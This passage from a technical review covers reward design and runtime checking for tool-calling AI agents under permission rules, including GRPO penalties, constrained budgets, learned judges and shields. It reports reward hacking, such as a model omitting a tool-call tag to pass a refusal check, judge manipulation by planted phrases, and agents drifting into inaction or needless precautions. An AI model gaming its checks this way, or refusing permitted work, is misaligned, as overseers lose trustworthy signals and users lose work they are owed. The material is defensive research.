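Yu proposed this reward for a rollout, though he did not train with it:

r = u − λv

As before, u records task success and v counts denied calls. In the simplest form of GRPO, a rollout's advantage is its reward minus the average reward in its group. Training reinforces rollouts with a positive advantage and discourages those with a negative one.

Suppose the banking assistant tries four times to pay Anna, with a different result each time.

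| Rollout | u | v | Reward, λ = 0.5 | Advantage, λ = 0.5 | Reward, λ = 2 | Advantage, λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pays Anna and the stranger | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | −1 | −0.5 |
| Pays only Anna | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Pays nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.25 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Pays only the stranger | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.75 | −2 | −1.5 |

When λ is 0.5, the rollout that pays both people scores above average, so training reinforces the forbidden transfer along with the correct one. When λ is 2, the rollout that pays nobody scores above average, so training reinforces doing nothing.

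Both problems shrink as clean successes become more common. In a group where two rollouts pay only Anna, one pays both people and one pays nobody, paying both has a negative advantage even at λ = 0.5, and paying nobody has a negative advantage even at λ = 2. A group without any clean success is harder, such as three rollouts that pay both people and one that pays nobody. Any λ below 1 then reinforces the violation, and any λ above 1 reinforces giving up. At λ = 1, all four rewards are equal, so the model learns nothing from the group.

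If a rule must always hold, completing the task by breaking it should score lower than failing the task while following it, which requires a λ above 1. Yang and colleagues' reward for narrow tools ranks the outcomes this way. If the agent then starts giving up, it is better to increase the share of attempts that succeed without breaking the rule, for example with SFT beforehand, than to lower λ.

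A very large λ causes another problem. GRPO usually also divides by the group's standard deviation, as in the formula that Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, start from:

A = (R − mean of the group's rewards) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

A larger λ spreads the rewards out, so dividing by their spread shrinks the part of the advantage that comes from success. In the table's group, paying only Anna has a higher advantage than paying nobody, but the gap falls from 1.79 at λ = 0.5 to 0.89 at λ = 2 and 0.20 at λ = 10. At λ = 10, the agent has little incentive to finish the task.

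A developer can avoid choosing λ by giving a reward of 1 for success without violations and 0 for everything else. In the same group, paying Anna alone would then be the only outcome with a positive advantage. However, paying the stranger would score the same as paying nobody, and the model would again learn nothing from a group with no violation-free success.

### Why the penalty has to change the best policy

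Researchers often add intermediate rewards to speed up reinforcement learning, which can accidentally change what the agent learns to do. In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell described a form of reward shaping that avoids this. It assigns each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds this amount to the reward when the agent moves from s to s′:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

For simplicity, suppose the discount factor γ, which reduces the value of later rewards, is 1. Suppose also that the potential is 0 at the start of the banking task, 1 after the assistant loads the transactions, 2 after it reads the notes, and 0 when the run ends. The assistant then receives extra rewards of 1, 1 and −2, which sum to zero. The extra rewards on every other route from the start to the end also sum to zero, so they cannot change which policy is best. Li and Shi (2026) point out in *RLVP* that this guarantee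 shows which extra rewards are safe but not which ones help.

A permission penalty is supposed to change the best policy. Under an outcome reward, paying only Anna scores the same as paying both her and the stranger, so the penalty has to make paying both score lower. Potential-based shaping cannot do this, because a potential that fell by λ when the assistant paid the stranger would have to return to zero at the end of the run, which would cancel the penalty.

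Permission training therefore gives up the guarantee, and errors in the checker affect which behaviour earns the most reward. If a rule wrongly forbids paying a bill found in a file, the reward will favour leaving that bill unpaid.

### Adjusting the penalty to meet a budget

Constrained optimisation replaces the fixed λ with a limit on violations. The developer sets a budget d, such as violations in 1% of trajectories, and training maximises task success subject to that limit. A standard method updates λ, known in this setting as a Lagrange multiplier, after each batch:

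λ ← max(0, λ + η(V − d))

V is the measured violation rate and η controls the size of the adjustment. With a budget of 1%, a measured rate of 10% and η = 5, λ rises by 0.45. λ falls when V is below the budget.

*SafeDojo* (2026), which trains models that control robots, uses an adjustable penalty multiplier for the usual reason: with a fixed penalty, the result depends heavily on the chosen weight, and training can still favour runs that break the rules but earn high rewards. An earlier paper, *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Free-form Natural Language Constraints and Pre-Trained Language Models* (Lou, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), applied this approach to rules written in ordinary English. One language model shortened each rule, and another converted the rule and a description of the agent's situation into vectors. If the vectors were similar, the method counted a violation. The agents moved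 through a grid or controlled a simulated robot, and did not call tools.

Girgis and colleagues adapted the method to GRPO. They standardise task success and each type of violation separately within the group, then combine the results:

A = λ_R Z_R − Σ λ_k Z_k

Z_R is the standardised success score, Z_k is the standardised score for violations of rule k, and the weights add up to 1. In the earlier group, the success scores become 1, 1, −1 and −1, and the violation scores become 1, −1, −1 and 1. Without separate standardisation, raising the weight of one rule would also change the influence of task success and of every other rule. Training can still favour either violation or inaction, since a weight of 0.2 on violations reinforces paying both people and a weight of 0.8 reinforces paying nobody, but the budget now determines which.

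The tests covered a grid with lava and a limited battery, a driving simulator and mathematical reasoning. Separate standardisation made training more stable on the grid, where the budgets for lava and low battery were 1% each. None of the tests involved permission rules for tools.

*GPAgentBench-2K* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses an agent that more closely resembles a tool-calling agent. It plays a family doctor who can question and examine a patient, order tests, diagnose, treat or refer, and it writes each action as tagged text with fields, much like a tool call. The reward depends on diagnosis and treatment, and the constraints include limits on missed referrals, unnecessary referrals and spending on tests. Constrained GRPO did better than reinforcement learning without constraints, but safety failures remained frequent. In both training and testing, the software allowed only actions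 that fitted the clinical workflow, so the agent never had to learn to diagnose before treating. The failures concerned which patients needed a specialist, which is a medical judgement that a simple permission rule could not settle.

Other experiments suggest difficulties in applying budgets to permissions. *Pareto-Dominant Clarification* (2026) limits the average number of questions a coding assistant asks the user per task. With budgets of 0.5 and 0.75, λ rose early and settled at a positive value, but with a budget of zero the assistant never complied within 80 rounds of training. Permission rules usually have a budget of zero, and λ can then never fall, because the measured rate cannot go below zero.

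A small positive budget avoids this, but it limits only the average. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) points out that a limit on expected cost does not directly express compliance on each request. If 1% of conversations contain a planted payment request, an assistant that obeys all of them still meets a 1% budget. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that an agent may break the constraint while λ is still adapting, so these methods do not replace a hard safety filter.

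The scoring program matters even more here than with a fixed penalty. *Safety as a Budget* (2026), which trains models that process images and text, found that its scorer's bias, rather than the budget, determined how λ moved. If a tool-permission checker wrongly flagged 3% of trajectories under a 1% budget, λ would keep rising until the agent stopped making the legitimate calls that were being flagged. The paper also found that group standardisation cancelled the effect of λ. This happens, for example, when every rollout in a group succeeds, because doubling λ then doubles both the differences between rewards and their standard deviation. A method that addressed both problems reduced harmful responses to 4.8%, compared with 8.9% under ordinary GRPO.

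### Penalising the call itself

The rewards described so far apply to whole trajectories, so if the assistant pays the stranger and then Anna, a negative advantage makes both payments less likely. Li and Shi's method penalises only the forbidden tool call. Li works at Pine AI, whose agents make phone calls for customers, and the paper's examples of violations include calling outside business hours and skipping authentication.

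Li and Shi's reward has two channels. One scores the outcome in the usual way. In the other, a deterministic rule engine checks every action and the state before it. The tokens of an action that breaks a rule receive a penalty of −λ, and the tokens of an action that meets an outstanding requirement, such as a mandatory lookup, receive a credit of +β. Li and Shi normalise the channels separately before combining them, so that the outcome reward does not outweigh a signal that only a few actions trigger.

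They justify the second channel with an argument about variance. GRPO learns only from differences within a group. If O is the outcome reward and Φ is an additional signal about the steps, the combined reward R = O + βΦ has this variance within the group:

Var(R) = Var(O) + β² Var(Φ) + 2β Cov(O, Φ)

When all rollouts fail or all succeed, the outcome has no variance and the first and last terms are zero, so any learning has to come from the second term. Suppose all four rollouts pay Anna and one also pays the stranger. An outcome reward alone scores all four the same, while a penalty lowers the score of the rollout that paid the stranger.

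The covariance matters when breaking a rule helps the agent succeed, because the penalty then counteracts the outcome reward and can cancel it. The two cancelled at λ = 1 in the group where three rollouts paid both people and one paid nobody.

Li and Shi argue that penalties provide useful variance more reliably than credits for progress do, because an untrained agent often breaks rules but may never get partway through a hard task. In one software-repair test, they ran a 30-billion-parameter model 156 times on problems with several failing tests. It never got any of those tests to pass, so a reward for the share of tests passed would have taught it nothing.

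A second repair experiment trained an eight-billion-parameter model on bugs it could almost never fix. With only an outcome reward, the model took about 1.5 productive actions per episode throughout training. With penalties and credits for individual actions, the figure rose to 6.5 in one run and 11.4 in another. The credits directly rewarded some of these actions, so part of the increase is unsurprising. Penalised behaviour, such as repeating a command that had just failed, also became less common, but the model did not learn to fix the bugs under either reward scheme.

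Li and Shi then tested compliance on simulated system-administration and customer-service tasks, with rules such as reading a file before changing it. Agents trained only on outcomes solved the tasks but broke rules in nearly every episode. The full method brought violations close to zero and kept task success high in models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters.

The more realistic test used TerminalBench, where an agent runs real shell commands inside isolated containers. The penalty applied to destructive commands, such as those that delete a directory or database. The table shows the averages and standard deviations for Qwen3-4B over five training runs.

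| | Outcome reward only | Outcome reward and penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 12.2% ± 7.6 | 9.7% ± 6.0 |
| Violations per episode | 3.71 ± 0.52 | 0.66 ± 0.63 |
| Productive actions per episode | About 4 | About 13 |

Violations fell by more than 80%, and not because the agent did less. But both versions failed about nine tasks in ten, so the result does not show whether the penalty would make a more capable agent less successful. Li and Shi acknowledge this limitation. They also state that a coding agent ran the experiments and wrote the paper under their direction, which makes independent replication especially desirable.

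### The inaction trap

Penalties for breaking rules can teach an agent not to act, because an agent that never acts never breaks a rule about its actions. Li and Shi call this failure the inaction trap and demonstrated it most clearly in theorem proving. They trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model to write proofs in Lean, penalising each proof step that produced an error. Without any reward for progress or for a finished proof, success fell to almost zero in all three runs. When they added a reward for progress, one run recovered completely, but the other two still collapsed. Three other reward designs, all without penalties, did not collapse in any run.

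From these and other experiments, Li and Shi derive four design rules:

1. Penalise specific actions that a program can verify, and never a lack of progress. The easiest way to avoid unproductive steps is to take no steps.
2. Keep the outcome reward as the main reason to act, and use the penalty only to influence how the agent acts.
3. Pair each penalty with a credit for the compliant action, such as the lookup that must come before a payment.
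4. Make sure the agent sometimes tries the compliant action, and choose actions to penalise and credit that it cannot fake.

The third and fourth rules address a weakness of penalties, which discourage one action without indicating a better one. In the simulated tasks, a version with the penalty but without the credits or the few scripted demonstrations did not reliably learn to both complete the tasks and comply. Li and Shi also reduced the penalties and credits once the agent complied consistently. Without this step, agents tended over time to produce long episodes with many unnecessary precautions.

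Rewards can reinforce a compliant action only if the agent tries it at least occasionally, as a separate task shows. The agent had to read an access-control file and request permission before changing a protected file. If it skipped either step, the write command reported success but changed nothing. The untrained model never read the access-control file, even with the rule in its prompt. Every method that relied only on rewards failed completely, because the agent never earned the credit for reading the file. After Li and Shi added a single demonstration, the agent succeeded on all the held-out tasks. This is a strong reason to combine demonstrations with reinforcement learning, at least for rules that require an unusual step.

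Even well-designed penalties may not be enough if the checks have little to do with success. On airline customer-service tasks, Li and Shi tried generic rules such as asking for confirmation before a risky call. The agent soon stopped making risky calls and its reward collapsed. Rules taken from the airline's procedures, such as looking up a reservation before changing it, avoided the collapse. So did more specific rules, such as a ban on changing basic-economy bookings. However, neither set beat an outcome reward on average. The main difficulty was working out which of the permitted changes the customer wanted, and the rules did not cover that.

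These airline results measure task reward, not violations, so the rule-based versions may still have been more compliant. But they show that an outcome reward does not always prevent inaction, since a large enough conflict between the rules and the task can outweigh it.

### Rewarding a correct procedure

Elkoussy and Perez took a different approach and gave most of the reward for following a procedure. They combined three terms:

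R = 0.5C + 0.25A + 0.25e^(−d)

C is the AgentLTL compliance score. A is 1 for a correct answer and 0.1 for a wrong answer in the correct format. The last term compares the agent's calls with a reference solution. The distance d increases by 1 for each missing, extra or incorrect tool, and by 0.5 for each correct tool called with different arguments. An exact match has a distance of 0 and receives the full 0.25.

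Suppose an agent has a compliance score of 0.8, gives a wrong answer in the right format and gets one set of arguments wrong. It earns 0.4 for compliance, 0.025 for the answer and about 0.15 for similarity to the reference, for a total of about 0.58. This partial credit makes rewards differ within a group even when every answer is wrong.

The second and third terms also discourage inaction. An agent that makes no calls may satisfy many prohibitions, but it gets no reward for correctness and very little for similarity to a reference that contains several calls. However, the similarity term lowers the reward for any permitted sequence of calls that differs from the reference. For example, Anna's payment is equally legitimate whether the assistant reads the notes before or after the transactions, but an order that differs from the reference gets a lower reward.

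Elkoussy and Perez generated 300 training tasks from 15 templates, which covered sequences, branches and steps repeated for each item in a list. Each task required three to seven calls and used up to four tools. To discourage memorisation, they varied which tool performed which step and sometimes added a call at the beginning or end. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct with LoRA in a single pass through the data, with 16 attempts at each task. Training took about 317 hours on one small computer with a graphics processor.

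Over those 4,800 attempts, average compliance rose from 0.51 to 0.77 and the answer score from 0.30 to 0.73. Compliance and accuracy also improved on held-out tasks. Elkoussy and Perez trained with all three terms together, so these figures do not show how much the compliance score contributed. Rewarding only answers and similarity might have produced much of the gain. The trained model still failed every benchmark task with loops inside loops and branches. Elkoussy and Perez suggest that partial credit cannot help when the agent completes no part of the procedure.

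### An earlier experiment with simulated tools

*Agent Safety Alignment via Reinforcement Learning* (Sha, Tian and colleagues, 2025), which predates both of those studies, describes training agents to choose between acting, refusing and asking the user. The agents were Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters, and a sandbox simulated their tools. Another language model generated user requests and tool outputs, each with a label such as benign, malicious or sensitive.

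The reward multiplied a formatting check by a test that depended on whether the request was labelled benign, malicious or sensitive, so failing either gave zero. For a benign request, the agent had to call a tool without asking for confirmation. For a malicious request, it had to refuse and make no call. For a sensitive request, it had to ask first, and the sandbox then returned "yes" or "no" at random. The agent earned the reward only if it acted after a "yes" or held back after a "no". This is a good way to train a confirmation rule, because the agent can't earn full reward by always acting or never acting.

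The table compares the original models with versions trained against both malicious users and malicious tools. Higher scores are better except on InjecAgent, a public test of prompt injection. The Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) measures whether a model makes correct tool calls.

| Test | 7B before | 7B after | 14B before | 14B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious requests (own test) | 0.9 | 99.9 | 5.6 | 99.2 |
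| Sensitive requests (own test) | 0 | 97.3 | 0 | 86.2 |
| Malicious tools (own test) | 0 | 92.5 | 0 | 94.6 |
| InjecAgent | 36.8 | 28.3 | 12.4 | 3.0 |
| BFCL | 95.3 | 91.3 | 95.5 | 67.3 |
| BFCL-Live | 75.2 | 54.7 | 74.8 | 42.2 |

The larger model lost 28 points on the main version of the public BFCL benchmark, so for that model the BFCL results do not support Sha and colleagues' conclusion that the training preserved general usefulness. Scores on their own test of useful behaviour did improve. The largest safety gains were on tests built around the same categories as the training data. Training only against malicious users raised the 14-billion-parameter model's score on InjecAgent, where higher is worse, from 12.4 to 51.4.

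The experiment also produced a clear case of a model satisfying a check without learning the intended behaviour. The first reward for malicious requests depended on whether the output contained the tag that marks a tool call. The model still tried to invoke tools but left out the tag. An untagged call might do nothing in a real harness, but the model had not learned to refuse. Sha and colleagues then trained a classifier to recognise refusals and also required it to judge the output a refusal.

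### Checkers and learned judges

A refusal classifier is a simple learned judge, a model that scores another model's behaviour. Judges can evaluate behaviour for which nobody has written a predicate. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) trains agents with GRPO to use tools safely and to refuse when necessary. It uses automated evaluators because, it notes, such behaviour often lacks objective labels.

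*Identify, Classify, Act* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a judge to decide whether the model's response followed each instruction in retrieved material. Some of these instructions are useful, such as a formatting rule in a tool's documentation, and others are prompt injections. The reward is the number of useful instructions followed, minus λ for each harmful one followed, plus a smaller term for correct formatting. This has the same structure as a reward for success minus violations, except that a language model determines both quantities.

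Training documents often contain both useful and harmful instructions, so a model cannot do well by ignoring all of them. Training raised the share of useful instructions that Qwen3-4B followed from 72.5% to 89.5%, and the share of harmful ones it rejected from 67.2% to 91.2%. A version trained only on harmful instructions rejected 92.8% of them but followed only 74.8% of the useful ones. Removing the reward for useful instructions also made the model refuse too much, and removing the penalty made it too compliant. Safety depended closely on the judge's accuracy, and the two rose and fell together when Shi and colleagues changed how they trained the judge.

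Li and Shi found that penalties worked much worse when a copy of the agent assigned them than when a deterministic rule did. They compared the two in a customer-service task where every attempt initially failed. The copy caught every violation, and 94% of the violations it reported were real. Even so, agents trained on its judgements completed no tasks and averaged 0.94 violations per episode, compared with 0.38 for agents trained on the rule. Freezing the copy during training did not help, so Li and Shi attribute the poor results to its false reports rather than to changes in the copy.

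The comparison is less conclusive than they claim. Success with the rule averaged 0.33 over three runs, with a standard deviation of 0.47, which is what one complete success and two complete failures would produce. The agent in that study also judged itself and received only penalties, while Shi and colleagues trained a separate judge and rewarded useful behaviour. Together, the two studies suggest that the judge needs careful training and the agent needs a reward for acting, but no direct comparison isolates the effect of either.

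Deterministic checks have their own loopholes, as the missing tag showed. Elkoussy and Perez's rule requires every identifier in an answer to appear in a tool result, so a refusal passes because it contains no identifiers. When they instructed models to answer only from retrieved evidence or refuse, most of the larger models' additional passing answers were refusals. Training on this rule alone would reward a model for refusing everything. The rule accepted 20.9% of answers, while a language-model judge rated only 6.4% as supported by evidence.

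A loophole in a checker is easier to repair than one in a judge, because someone can read the rule, change it and replay old trajectories to test the new version. A judge may respond to wording in ways nobody anticipated. For example, an agent might learn that writing "the customer has confirmed this" makes a judge more likely to approve a payment, whereas that sentence would have no effect on a gate built like NOMOS.

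Judges can still help find violations that the rules miss. On airline tasks, the self-judging model predicted failures better than the specific rules did, scoring 0.63 against 0.23 on F1, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms. When Li and Shi used the same judgements as a training reward, the agent's task reward fell to zero. They therefore recommend such a judge only for diagnosis after a run. A developer could use it to flag suspicious trajectories for a person to examine, then add any missing rule to the checker before training again.

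## Why free-text actions are harder than a fixed list of actions

Much of the theory behind checkers and penalties comes from work on agents that choose from a short list of actions, such as the moves in a game. A program can test every action on the list before the agent acts. But a tool call is text that the model writes, and there are far too many possible texts to test them all. This limits what a checker can guarantee and makes it harder to predict what the model will learn from a penalty.

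### Testing every action in advance

In reinforcement learning, a shield is a program that overrides an agent's action when the action would break a formal rule. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) gives an algorithm for building shields from rules in temporal logic. Goodall, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026), in *Formal Methods for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, explain the underlying method with a small version of Pac-Man. The agent has five actions (up, down, left, right and continue) and must collect food without ever meeting a ghost. The method has four steps:

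1. A labelling function states which facts hold in each state of the game, such as "ghost" when the agent and the ghost are on the same square.
2. The rule becomes a monitor, a machine with a fixed number of states that reads the labels. The ghost rule needs only two states, one for "not broken" and one for "broken".
3. A program pairs every state of the game with every state of the monitor. The agent breaks the rule exactly when it reaches a pair whose monitor state is "broken".
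4. The program finds the safe set, which contains every pair from which some way of playing avoids the "broken" state with probability 1.

A shield can then mask any move that might take the agent out of the safe set. Masking sets the move's probability to zero and rescales the rest. If the agent would go left with probability 0.5, up with 0.2, and take each of three other actions with 0.1, masking "left" raises "up" to 0.4 and each of the others to 0.2.

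The safe set also rules out moves that break no rule immediately but cause trouble later, such as entering a dead end with the ghost close behind, which traps the agent. A board of 100 squares with one ghost has 10,000 combinations of positions and 50,000 combinations of positions and actions, so a computer can easily test them all.

*Follow the STARs* (2025) describes shields as treating the agent as a black box and intervening only when a violation would otherwise be certain. But a shield still needs at least an approximate model of when each action is unsafe, which *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* identifies as the method's main drawback.

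Writing the rules in ordinary language makes this harder, but the actions can remain simple. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Constraints* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2020) introduced a test environment called HazardWorld. In its grid version, an agent moves in four directions and collects objects. Crowd workers wrote 984 rules about lava, water and grass in their own words. Some rules limit how often the agent may enter a kind of square, some set a minimum distance from it, and others depend on what the agent has already done, such as "Make sure you don't walk on water after walking on grass."

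A neural network reads the rule and marks each square in the agent's view as forbidden or allowed. It also estimates how many times the agent may enter a forbidden square, and it tracks where the agent has been for rules that depend on this history. A second network uses this information to choose a move. In tests with unseen rule texts and changed rewards, the agent earned up to 11 times as much reward as the comparison methods, which broke the rules up to 1.8 times as often. Yang and colleagues still considered the benchmark far from solved.

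The marks in HazardWorld are only an input to the second network, so the agent can still step onto a forbidden square. A shield would be easy to add, though, because each move leads to one known square and a program could look up whether that square is marked. In HazardWorld the rule is the hard part to interpret, but with a tool call, a program may also have trouble interpreting the action.

### More actions than a program can test

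An agent with five tools, each of which accepts one of three preset arguments, has 15 possible actions. Now suppose one argument is a free text of 50 tokens, and the model's vocabulary has 100,000 tokens. The number of possible arguments is:

100,000^50 = 10^250

Most of these texts are nonsense. But even if only ten tokens made sense at each position, 10^50 texts would remain.

A gate can still work, because it checks only the call that the agent proposes. A shield's other functions are harder, because a program can't test every possible text, so it can't mask the unsafe ones or prove that the agent always has a permitted way to continue. Tests and training examples cover only a tiny sample of the possible texts. The number of states grows too, since the state includes the whole conversation and all the data behind the tools.

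### Text is a poor guide to effects

Different commands can have the same effect. An agent can destroy a file's contents by deleting the file, overwriting it or moving another file into its place, and a rule that looks for the delete command covers only the first of these. Predicates that search for particular words have the same limitation, as does Li and Shi's penalty for destructive shell commands, which can cover only the commands its rules recognise.

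The same command can also have different effects. Deleting a file does little harm if there is another copy and a lot if there isn't. Ordinary business tools have this problem too. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) discusses a shop that allows refunds only to the original payment method or a gift card. The refund call contains an order number and a payment method, but not how the customer originally paid. That information is in the shop's database and may never have appeared in the conversation.

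Some rules concern the meaning of a text, such as a rule that an assistant must not disclose a customer's medical condition. A predicate can search a message for the condition's name, but a message about an appointment at a specialist clinic may disclose the condition without naming it. Another message may contain the name only because the assistant is refusing to discuss it. The rule language that Kamath and colleagues designed can measure a text's length, join texts and test whether one contains another, but none of these operations can determine what a message discloses.

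A language model could judge the message, but its verdict would be less reliable than a fixed test. Kamath and colleagues used a specialised judge, DynaGuard, to check a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 agent's calls against the policy in their shop tasks. The agent followed the policy in 77.1% of tasks, up from 37.7% without a judge, but the share of tasks it completed within the policy fell from 25.5% to 9.6%.

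### Which words a penalty changes

When a game-playing agent makes a forbidden move, a penalty applies to a single choice. A tool call consists of many choices, and most of them may be harmless. The probability of a payment call is the product of the probabilities of its parts:

P(call) = P(tool name) × P(recipient | tool name) × P(amount | tool name, recipient)

Leave the amount aside, and suppose the assistant chooses `send_money` with probability 0.8 and then picks Anna or the stranger with equal probability. It pays each of them with probability 0.4. Training could halve the stranger's share in two ways:

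| Change | Pays the stranger | Pays Anna |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the stranger half as often | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Uses `send_money` half as often | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Only the first change teaches the rule. A penalty on every token of the call, like Li and Shi's, encourages both changes. The reward for rollouts that pay Anna counteracts the second by making `send_money` more likely again, but only if there are enough of these rollouts.

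A developer could instead penalise only the tokens that specify the recipient. This requires a checker that reports which argument broke the rule, but sometimes no argument did. If the assistant changes a booking without first authenticating the customer, every word of the call may be correct, and the mistake is that the authentication step is missing. When a message discloses something it shouldn't, several sentences together may break the rule.

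An agent also learns less from each rejected call when actions are text. In a game on a small board, the same move in the same position recurs often, so one violation can be enough to learn how to handle it. A tool-calling agent rarely sees the same conversation twice and may phrase the same forbidden request differently each time. Training on one wording helps with the others only if the model generalises. HazardWorld tested generalisation to new wordings of a rule, but its agent chose from four fixed moves, so the results don't show whether an agent generalises across different wordings of a forbidden action.

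### The banking rule in a shell or a browser

These difficulties depend on the tool. Suppose the bank's rule still allows payments only to a recipient the user named, but the assistant now works through a web browser or a shell, which runs typed commands.

| Tool | What the agent writes | Where the recipient appears | What a checker must know besides the conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| `send_money` | A recipient and an amount | In an argument of the call | How names match account numbers |
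| Shell | A command or script | In the command, or in a file that the command uses | What the command will do and what the file contains |
| Browser | A click or some typed text | On the page, perhaps entered several steps earlier | What the page contains at the moment of the click |

A `send_money` call is always a payment, and the checker can read the recipient from a known argument. With a shell command, the checker must first determine whether it makes a payment at all, which may depend on another program or on data that doesn't appear in the command.

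In a browser, the final click on "Confirm" is the same action whether the form contains Anna's account number or the stranger's, so a rule that checks only the text of that action can't distinguish the two payments. Typing the stranger's number is a distinct action, but penalizing it could punish a mistake that the agent would have corrected before confirming. Penalizing the click instead could discourage all payments.

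The bank could avoid much of this by checking payments in its own payment service, where every payment arrives as a recipient and an amount, however the agent makes it. The rule also depends on what the user asked for, so the service would need to receive that information in a way that the agent can't alter.

### Narrow tools

The simplest remedy is to give the agent fewer choices. The bank could offer only `send_money`, with the recipient chosen from the account's 20 known payees and the amount limited to whole euros up to 1,000. That leaves 20,000 possible payments, few enough for a program to test each one against the rules. It would also be easier to penalize the choice of a wrong recipient, because the agent would make that choice in one step, from a list.

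A fixed list of actions limits the assistant to what the designers foresaw. It could not pay a new plumber or settle a bill of 40.50 euros if the list did not include that recipient or amount, and each new kind of task would need another tool. Adding even one free-text field brings back some of the problems of free-text actions. For example, a payment's subject line can reveal private information even when the recipient and amount are acceptable.

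### Checking a call while the model writes it

Kamath and colleagues keep arguments open-ended but check them while the model is generating the call. Their system, Agent-C, combines typed arguments with contracts, which are formal conditions that a call must satisfy. With open models, it works as follows:

1. The model generates a tool name and then each argument. If an argument has the wrong type, such as text where the tool needs a number, the software discards that argument and the model tries again.
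2. Once the call is complete, read-only functions fetch the facts that the rules need, such as whether the refund would go to the original payment method.
3. A solver determines whether the events so far, the proposed call and the rules are consistent, allowing for any calls that might follow.
4. If they are, the tool runs. If not, the software discards the whole call, back to the start of the tool name, and the model tries again up to a fixed limit.

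Commercial providers don't give access to the probabilities of all possible next tokens, so with their models Agent-C has to request a complete new call. Kamath and colleagues compared the two methods on Qwen3-8B in the shop tasks. Requesting complete calls discarded about 257 tokens each time the agent ran, compared with 18 when the software could go back partway. The agent also completed fewer tasks when it had to request complete calls, 36.5% compared with 42.1%.

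The next table gives results for the ordinary shop tasks, which come from τ-bench. A task counts as completed only if the agent also followed the policy.

| Model | Followed the policy, no guard | Followed the policy, Agent-C | Completed, no guard | Completed, Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 23.5% | 100% | 11.3% | 42.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 37.7% | 100% | 25.5% | 53.3% |
| GPT-5 | 91.9% | 100% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
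| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.0% | 100% | 76.5% | 80.5% |

Part of the rise in completion comes from how completion is defined, since a task finished by breaking a rule did not count before. The difference was larger in 17 shop tasks where a manipulative customer wanted something forbidden. Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the policy in 23.5% of these tasks without a guard and in all of them with Agent-C. The checks also take time. On ordinary tasks, Qwen3-32B averaged 480 seconds with Agent-C and 333 without it.

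Kamath and colleagues prove that every call Agent-C releases is consistent with the formal rules. As with LeanGuard, the proof doesn't cover whether the written policy was translated correctly into those rules or whether the facts are accurate. It also assumes that no other process changes the data behind the tools. This assumption can fail in a bank, where a customer may change an account through an app while the assistant is working on it.

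The record of events can also depend on free text. Some rules require the customer's explicit approval, so Kamath and colleagues added a tool called `action_confirmed`, which records that the customer agreed. An agent that misreads "maybe, let me think" as a "yes" could call this tool and meet the formal requirement without the customer's approval. NOMOS avoids this weakness by not treating the model's own statements as facts, although its predicates still depend on an interpretation of the user's words.

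### Turning text into events

In *MENTOR*, Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026) use a separate language model, called a labeller, to turn text into events that a checker can use. Their main example is a manual for booking business trips. An employee must check the distance before booking, may not fly if it is under 500 kilometres, and may book business class only if there is an urgent reason and no economy seat is available.

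Before deployment, Claude Opus 5 translates the manual into formal rules. Software then converts the rules about order into a game in which the agent chooses tool calls and the environment chooses their results. At each position in the game, the software marks tools as unsafe if calling them would break a rule immediately or make a later violation unavoidable, and as progressing if calling them would help complete an outstanding duty, such as the booking itself. The agent then has a set of safe actions again, as in Pac-Man. This works because each position records only the events that matter to the rules, so thousands of differently worded conversations can share a position.

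At run time, the labeller reads the user's request and fills in a fixed form, for example:

`request_travel(Toronto, Chicago, class=business, urgent=false)`

When a tool returns free text, the labeller assigns it one label from a short list, such as "500 km or more", or no label. Ordinary code then makes the decisions. If the agent tries to book a train before checking the distance, Mentor blocks the call, quotes the rule about distances and suggests the exact `check_distance` call. If the agent tries to book business class, a solver finds an argument the rules allow, and Mentor suggests economy.

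The classical proof for Pac-Man assumes the labels are correct, because the game's software tracks where the ghost is. In Mentor, the labels come from a language model that can make mistakes, and the proof doesn't cover this step. If the model labels "about 480 km by road" as "500 km or more", the checker will correctly apply the rules to a false fact and allow a forbidden flight. A labeller that is right 99% of the time makes at least one mistake in 18% of runs with 20 independent labels.

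Anand and colleagues measured how much the labeller matters. They used two sets of tasks from *MANTRA*, one called Sneaky Sasquatch, where the agent's jobs include treating patients, and one based on the shop tasks in τ²-bench. The table shows how often the agent passed the benchmark's checks in all three runs.

| Labeller | Sneaky Sasquatch, Qwen3-8B agent | Sneaky Sasquatch, Gemma 4 agent | Shop, Qwen3-8B agent | Shop, Gemma 4 agent |
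|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 79% | 35% | 31% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 70% | 62% | 39% | 33% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained as a labeller | 68% | 60% | 44% | 28% |
| Five open models without this training | 2–7% | 5–9% | 35–44% | 25–28% |

On Sneaky Sasquatch, a poor labeller was worse than no shield. Without a shield, both agents passed five runs out of five on at least 23% of the tasks, which is a harder test than passing three out of three. In the shop, the choice of labeller made little difference. A developer would need to test the labeller on each new set of tasks, since good results in one domain are weak evidence of good results in another.

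Training a small model can fix much of the problem. Qwen3-4B learned to reproduce GPT-4.1's labels, and the researchers tested it on groups of tasks left out of its training. But the labels it learned from included any mistakes GPT-4.1 had made. The labeller also reads tool results, so instructions planted in them can reach it. The fixed list of labels limits the harm, because a deceived labeller can only return a wrong label and can't make a tool call. However, a wrong label may still allow a forbidden call.

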